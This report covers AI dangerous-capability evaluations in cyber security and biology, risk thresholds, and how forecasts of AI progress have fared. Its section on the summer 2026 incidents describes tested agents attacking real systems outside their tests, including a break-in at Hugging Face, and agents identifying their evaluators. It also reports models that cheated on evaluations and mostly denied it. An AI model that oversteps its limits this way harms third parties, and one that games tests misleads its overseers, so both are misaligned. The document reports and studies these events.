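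Testing at a fixed low compute budget can understate how fast capabilities are growing, as well as their current level. AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the comparison to seven benchmarks. According to The Decoder, larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25%, and newer models gained the most. AISI is less sure about fields other than cyber security, because some of METR's results suggest that large budgets do not help on all software tasks.

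Irregular proposes choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for most attempts to finish. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. An efficient attacker would choose the budget where this cost is lowest, but a determined one might spend more.

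### A harder network

AISI replaced its ranges with harder ones during 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives results for the hardest, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps. The goal was to obtain a credential for an administrator's account, and AISI deliberately planned no route to it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

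| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78%. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), so a limit of 50 million tokens would have turned at least half of its successes into failures.

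Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* adds that AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts throughout the year and that progress still exceeded them.

The test was easier than AISI intended. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without any passwords, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards and a Windows feature that protects stored credentials. The network had automated defences, but nobody was watching it or responding to alarms.

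The biggest difference between these tests and a well-run company is probably the lack of human defenders. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 52% on tests of evading detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but was clearly better at finding and exploiting weaknesses. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. On the other hand, a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the Zero Energy results, which AISI calls "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

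Peter Haigh of the NCSC considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own, given the security he commonly sees. But he doesn't think the result shows that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

Defenders need to know how soon anyone could use such a model without safeguards as much as they need to know its score. AISI found in mid-2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. With the same lag, an open model of similar ability to GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September, would arrive between January and April 2027, at most about five months after AISI published the Zero Energy result. Haigh expects one sometime in 2027 and tells organisations to treat any risk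 analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, agents being tested by several organisations attacked real systems outside the tests. One of these organisations was AISI, which was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, agents used that access against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

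By April, AISI's measures had shown that models could carry out attacks with many steps. Because the tests instructed models to attack, they did not show whether a model would attack something it wasn't told to. An incident like AISI's requires a model that is capable, tends to exceed its instructions and has a way out of the test environment. The time horizon and the ranges measure only capability.

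Other research had pointed to the remaining two conditions. In March, AISI introduced a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of isolated test environments. In April, it reported that an agent in such an environment had identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

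A model that breaks the rules of a test to get a better score may also break other limits to reach its goal, so the cheating result was a relevant warning. But AISI published this result, the most direct evidence of that tendency, on 21 July, after OpenAI agents under test had already broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The indicators had given warning of hacking ability before the break-in.

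In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Repeating the same simulations with each new model would be a better guide to the risk of accidents than another capability score, provided that models behave the same way in simulations as elsewhere.

Because of the incidents, AISI also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It could not resume most of its testing until the start of October, so the pause covered the month when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet disconnected.

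Deliberate misuse is harder to compare with the warnings. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These attacks fit the trend, but "AI-assisted" could mean anything from an AI-written email to an attack by an autonomous agent, so they are weak evidence that the tests predicted real harm.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

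A cyberattack takes place entirely on computers, so a test can include almost every step. Biology also requires laboratory work, which a written test leaves out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners do that work.

Researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The core sequence was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus not known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group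 each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have done anything from cutting the success rate to about a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without language models and 40% with them, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% nine times out of ten would take roughly 350 people in each group.

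The models look somewhat more helpful when the steps are considered separately. In the group with language models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, though this difference could be due to chance. A larger share of that group also reached 21 of the 22 tracked stages. Combining the tasks gives an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. A modest benefit seems most likely, but the trial doesn't rule out no benefit.

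The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group backed by leading AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The researchers registered their main measure before the work began and their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group, which limits how far anyone could have shaped the result.

### Why written scores did not carry over

Models outperformed experts on some written biology tests, including tests of planning and troubleshooting experiments. Experts write those questions in precise technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the trial, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with language models placed their first orders sooner than the others, but were no more likely to order the right things.

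Some of the necessary skill, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, is also hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Another reason could be that people used the models poorly, since 40% of those who had them never uploaded a photograph of their work. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have helped.

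AISI has reported a much larger effect on planning. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. Both results can be true, because even if AI helps many more people write a workable plan, few more will complete the whole job if most fail at the lab work.

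The trial can't settle the question for the models of 2026, because most of the models its participants could use predated GPT-5, which became available only near the end. By June 2026, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 12.5 points above GPT-5's. Newer models may make fewer mistakes in choosing sequences and materials, which would remove one of the obstacles in the trial. They may help less with manual skill, so progress in software won't necessarily carry over to laboratory work.

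Other changes could matter as much as better general models. Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology models, automated laboratory equipment and users more practised with AI. They tested beginners working alone, and caution against treating their result as a worst case. Trained biologists might gain more because they can recognise a bad answer. A new trial with 2026 models would provide much better evidence, but it would need hundreds of people and take several months, during which newer models would appear.

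### From test results to thresholds

Developers use these tests to decide how strongly to protect a model. OpenAI's framework has a "High" and a "Critical" level for cyber security. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

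OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. In August, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and in September it gave the model that rating. Zero Energy later supported the second part of the definition of Critical, since the models, given only a goal, found their own way through a hardened network. It didn't show that they could break into many critical systems in the real world. The September rating came almost three months before AISI's result, so waiting for that outside confirmation would have meant releasing the model with weaker protection.

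Biology thresholds usually depend on how much a model helps a person with basic training make a known weapon, or helps experts make a worse one. In biology too, companies have acted before they had proof. Anthropic placed stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed such a threshold. Opus 4 was among the models in the laboratory trial, but the trial's interval is too wide to show whether the safeguards were necessary.

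How much evidence a developer should require depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, C the cost of a false alarm and L the cost of a missed warning. Protection is worth it when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or

p > C / (C + L).

If a missed warning does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, a developer should act once the probability that the danger is real exceeds about 5%. Acting on every alarm with a 10% probability would therefore be right, even though nine out of ten would be false.

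False alarms still do harm. Strict safeguards can block security staff who want to find flaws in their own systems, or scientists who work on vaccines. A late release also delays the benefits of a model, and people may stop taking warnings seriously after several false ones. The harm is smaller if developers can restrict the dangerous abilities and leave the rest of the model available.

Such restrictions are imperfect. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If attempts were independent, a user who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer from Astra. Monitoring can stop a user before the tenth attempt, but only while the developer controls access to the model.

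A missed warning in cyber security can lead to theft or long outages, though victims can often restore their systems and fix the flaw that let the attacker in. A missed warning in biology could lead to an epidemic that kills many people and has no comparable fix. It therefore makes sense to act at a lower probability of danger in biology, even though the evidence that AI helps attackers is stronger in cyber security. Releasing a model's weights openly calls for more caution in both fields, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

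## How forecasts based on these indicators have turned out

Several forecasts of AI progress from 2025 and early 2026 can now be compared with the results. Most were too low, but those for the best-known programming benchmark were too high.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if it specifies a quantity, a date and a way to settle the answer. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), for example, asked for the best score on SWE-bench Verified by 31 December 2025. Nobody could score a forecast that AI would "transform programming soon", because two people could look at the same facts and disagree about whether it had come true.

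For yes-or-no questions, a common measure is the Brier score:

(p − outcome)²,

where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. AI Digest's survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median probabilities were 60% for cyber security, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the average score is (0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49) / 3, or 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

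A forecaster predicting a quantity should give an interval, and 80% intervals should contain the result about eight times out of ten. The forecast should also be more accurate than simply extending the trend line, since otherwise the forecaster has added nothing to it.

Three results say almost nothing about whether a forecaster's probabilities are reliable in general, which is known as calibration. Even a longer list of AI forecasts says less than it seems to, because one strong model can raise every score at once. If n forecast errors all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as informative as that of

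n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent errors. Ten errors with a correlation of 0.5 count for fewer than two. In AI Digest's survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering, and those who answered afterwards generally gave higher forecasts.

### Benchmark scores at the end of 2025

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made a purely statistical forecast in February 2025. They used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They fitted a straight line to the ratings of record-setting models over time, then an S-curve from rating to benchmark score:

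rating = c × date + d

score = σ(e × rating + f).

In tests on older data, the method's typical error for record-setting models was 9.5 percentage points. Some of those tests involved predictions only two months ahead, whereas the real forecast was for almost a year ahead.

The 421 people in AI Digest's survey relied on their own judgement. About three-quarters said they had some experience in AI. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was unusually optimistic about the pace of progress. The table compares both sets of forecasts with the results that Epoch AI reports.

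| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, for January 2026 | Survey median, for end of 2025 | Result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is an expert baseline) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | – | 40% | 40.7% |

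The statistical method's forecasts were slightly closer than the survey's on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but much worse on RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues used the best public results for the first two, but for RE-Bench they had only METR's results, from agents that METR had put little effort into improving. They expected a score of 1 on RE-Bench in December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The result fell inside the interval, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the interval spans almost eight years. The survey's close match on RE-Bench is also less certain than it looks, because the score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks.

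Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out inference scaling, but their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Their S-curve assumed that a model could eventually score 100%, while OpenAI's later audit implies a practical limit of about 84%. Before the audit, Epoch AI had doubted that faulty tasks explained the shortfall. On Cybench, both forecasts were far too low. Some survey respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because they might draw scrutiny.

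### A time-horizon forecast that lasted seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best model at the end of the year would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. On 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called this forecast much too conservative. METR had since estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Of the 19 software tasks in the suite that were longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

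Her January forecast started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours and mostly followed the slower trend since 2019. The next table shows what that horizon would be at the end of 2026, 13 months after the model's release, at different growth rates.

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months (original trend since 2019) | 18 hours |
| 129 days (since 2023) | 42 hours |
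| 89 days (since 2024) | about 110 hours |

METR published the two faster rates only after her January forecast, and either would have put the result above her 80th percentile. So the choice of trend mattered more than any adjustment she made to it.

No reliable direct measurement of the December time horizon exists, because METR's older tasks are too short. If the horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since Opus 4.6, as METR's November update suggests, it would be about 80 hours in December. The same growth from 5 hours, the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, would give 34 hours. The median forecast of 24 hours was almost certainly too low, but 100 hours may prove too high.

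Cotra also questions what such long horizons mean. A month of software work is easier to divide into parts than an hour of debugging, so an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size if other agents could plan the work and keep records. She doubts this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly could take two months.

Her other January forecasts had mixed results. She expected the Epoch Capabilities Index to reach 169 by the end of the year, and it was already at about 167 in September. She also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $110 billion in December, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed that by November.

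### Experts and superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with excellent records of forecasting politics and world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared them with specialists on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The 169 participants made their forecasts in 2022 on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. These questions provide better evidence about general forecasting skill than 38 questions about AI would, because they are less closely related to each other.

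Both groups underestimated AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that their forecasts were too low for scores on MATH, on the general-knowledge test MMLU and on QuaLITY, a test of reading long texts. The institute's newer panel also gave low median forecasts for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, and the institute thinks recent results show that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But the panel's forecasts varied widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected the best model to solve at least 60% of those problems by 2030.

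In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. His own estimates from March 2025 were also too low. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months typically took six to 18 months.

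Todd's ranking is useful evidence about that period, but it doesn't show that company leaders are better forecasters. They make many loose predictions, so the result depends on which ones are counted. If progress had stalled in 2025, the cautious groups would have ranked higher without being any more skilful.

### AI 2027 and its grades

AI 2027, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, depicts AI taking over all coding at the start of 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. It was never the team's median forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. The others had later medians, and the post describes the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for fast progress.

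*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February 2026 that quantitative progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75%, with data up to July. A pace of 50% means that something took twice as long as predicted. For instance, OpenAI's valuation was predicted to reach $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario was published, but it took six months, until October, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

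| Prediction | AI 2027 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Two different curves | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |

The time horizon forecast has two grades because the curve on the scenario's published chart contained an error. Progress kept up with the underlying model's prediction but fell behind the published curve.

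The overall grade depends on how the predictions are weighted. Averages over categories ranged from 58% to 66%, whereas individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. A critic in a discussion on Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centres. The authors estimated that AI's uplift to software research, which drives the whole scenario, was only 17% of the predicted level. One author replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's projection.

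At 65% of the predicted pace, the events of 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, they would run from about August 2027 to December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, so their version of the 65% estimate was between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### How the authors' dates moved

Kokotajlo's median forecasts moved later until early 2026 and then earlier, although the milestone he was forecasting changed. The Automated Coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is reached when the company would rather do research with AI alone than with a team of the best human researchers without AI.

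| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| About January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

The April move comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) relied less on time horizons. They could not tell what horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift minus 1, since an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. For example, if uplift is 1.5, doubling uplift minus 1 from 0.5 to 1 raises uplift to 2.

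The largest change came on 10 November, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have, which they reckoned was five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

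All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The authors' simple extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their main model gave February 2027 once they restricted it to scenarios that match the 1.7 figure. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

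These methods agree partly because they share METR's estimate and Anthropic's internal figures as inputs. METR's range for Anthropic's overall acceleration was 1.3 to 3, which gives 1.2 to 2.4 for AI's contribution by the same calculation. The result had a probability below 4% under the model, which is also a reason to trust the model less, and Lifland and colleagues could not settle on an explanation for the miss. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks many people were responding late to earlier evidence, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described much of the acceleration.

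### Metaculus and the median of 2050

Other groups give much later dates. In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus predicted "weakly general AI" for August 2028 and the "first general AI system" for October 2032. Both dates had moved later, even though benchmark progress had been faster than most people expected.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, and its superforecasters gave 2047. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The date also assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, to which the panel gave a median probability of 80%. Without that assumption, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing would be later than 2050.

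Different definitions explain part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. An AI could replace AI researchers without matching the best lawyers or architects. But the AI Futures Project's milestone for automating all white-collar work is close to the panel's definition of AGI, and the project gives it at least a 35% chance before 2028. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the pace of progress. The panel also gave its answers before METR's November report.

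### What a slowdown in compute would do

A forecast can also go wrong because the growth in inputs changes. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this with two equations:

horizon = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

C is training compute, E is the compute spent on experiments, and A measures how efficiently algorithms use training compute. F converts the product of A and C into a time horizon. In the second equation, more experiments speed up algorithmic progress, while β allows for ideas becoming harder to find.

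Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, the result is

growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute,

where γ is the percentage increase in the horizon for each 1% increase in A × C. Past data show steady growth in both compute and horizons, which implies that γ is constant. If compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, the growth rate halves on a logarithmic scale, and a doubling time of 7 months becomes 14.

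Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows around 2028. AI with a 50% chance of completing one-month tasks would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the doublings they require come after the slowdown.

The equations leave out human and AI research labour, so they exclude a software-only feedback loop in which AI improves algorithms without more compute. Adding human labour changes little, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Data from two families of open models roughly fit a constant γ, although the relation flattens among the largest models.

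It is too early to test the predicted delay, but the proportional link between compute growth and capability growth already looks doubtful. If the link held, a doubling time of 3.6 months instead of 7 would mean that the exponential growth rate of compute had nearly doubled. METR, however, was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. The model could still be right if experimental compute grew faster. If AI's own research labour caused the acceleration, the model is missing an important input.

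### Why forecasts missed

New methods caused the clearest underestimates. The index's own test forecast from September 2024 was too low because of reasoning models, and a forecaster who used METR's trend since 2019 missed the faster growth that followed. Pimpale and colleagues had anticipated this problem but had no data to estimate its size.

Other forecasts turned out too high because of flawed tests. Pimpale and colleagues, AI Digest's survey and AI 2027 all predicted higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than models achieved. Because the same defective tasks limited every score, the three forecasts count as only one piece of evidence.

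Forecasters also misjudged how test results would carry over to other work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the author says he had expected time horizons on easy-to-check software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but they now seem to be about twenty times as long. He thinks horizons on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, a much smaller gap than the one Naam calculates from OpenAI's data. An accurate forecast of the time horizon on one set of tasks can therefore be a poor guide to what AI can do on others.

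The survey's median forecast for combined annualized revenue at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Combined revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and the same expected growth from that figure would have given a forecast of about $22 billion. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew almost fivefold, when many forecasters expected it to double or triple.

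Vague definitions can make a forecast impossible to score even after the event. For example, a forecast of either 11 or 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon could be right, depending on how METR counts cheating. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have the same problem, because forecasters can switch from one milestone to another without admitting an error.

### How far ahead extrapolation has worked

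Extrapolation has worked well over periods of about a year. Forecasts of benchmark scores over that period were usually within 20 percentage points of the actual results, and the recent trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index has held for two years. Extrapolation worked less well for quantities that grow exponentially, such as METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete. Starting from o1's time horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024, a seven-month doubling time gives 2.7 hours for February 2026, but METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

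The choice of trend matters more as forecasts extend beyond a year. From the same starting point, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months will be three times as long after one year as one that doubles every seven months, and more than nine times as long after two. A two-year forecast should therefore give a range that includes both rates, and allow separately for a slowdown in compute or a further acceleration from AI research.
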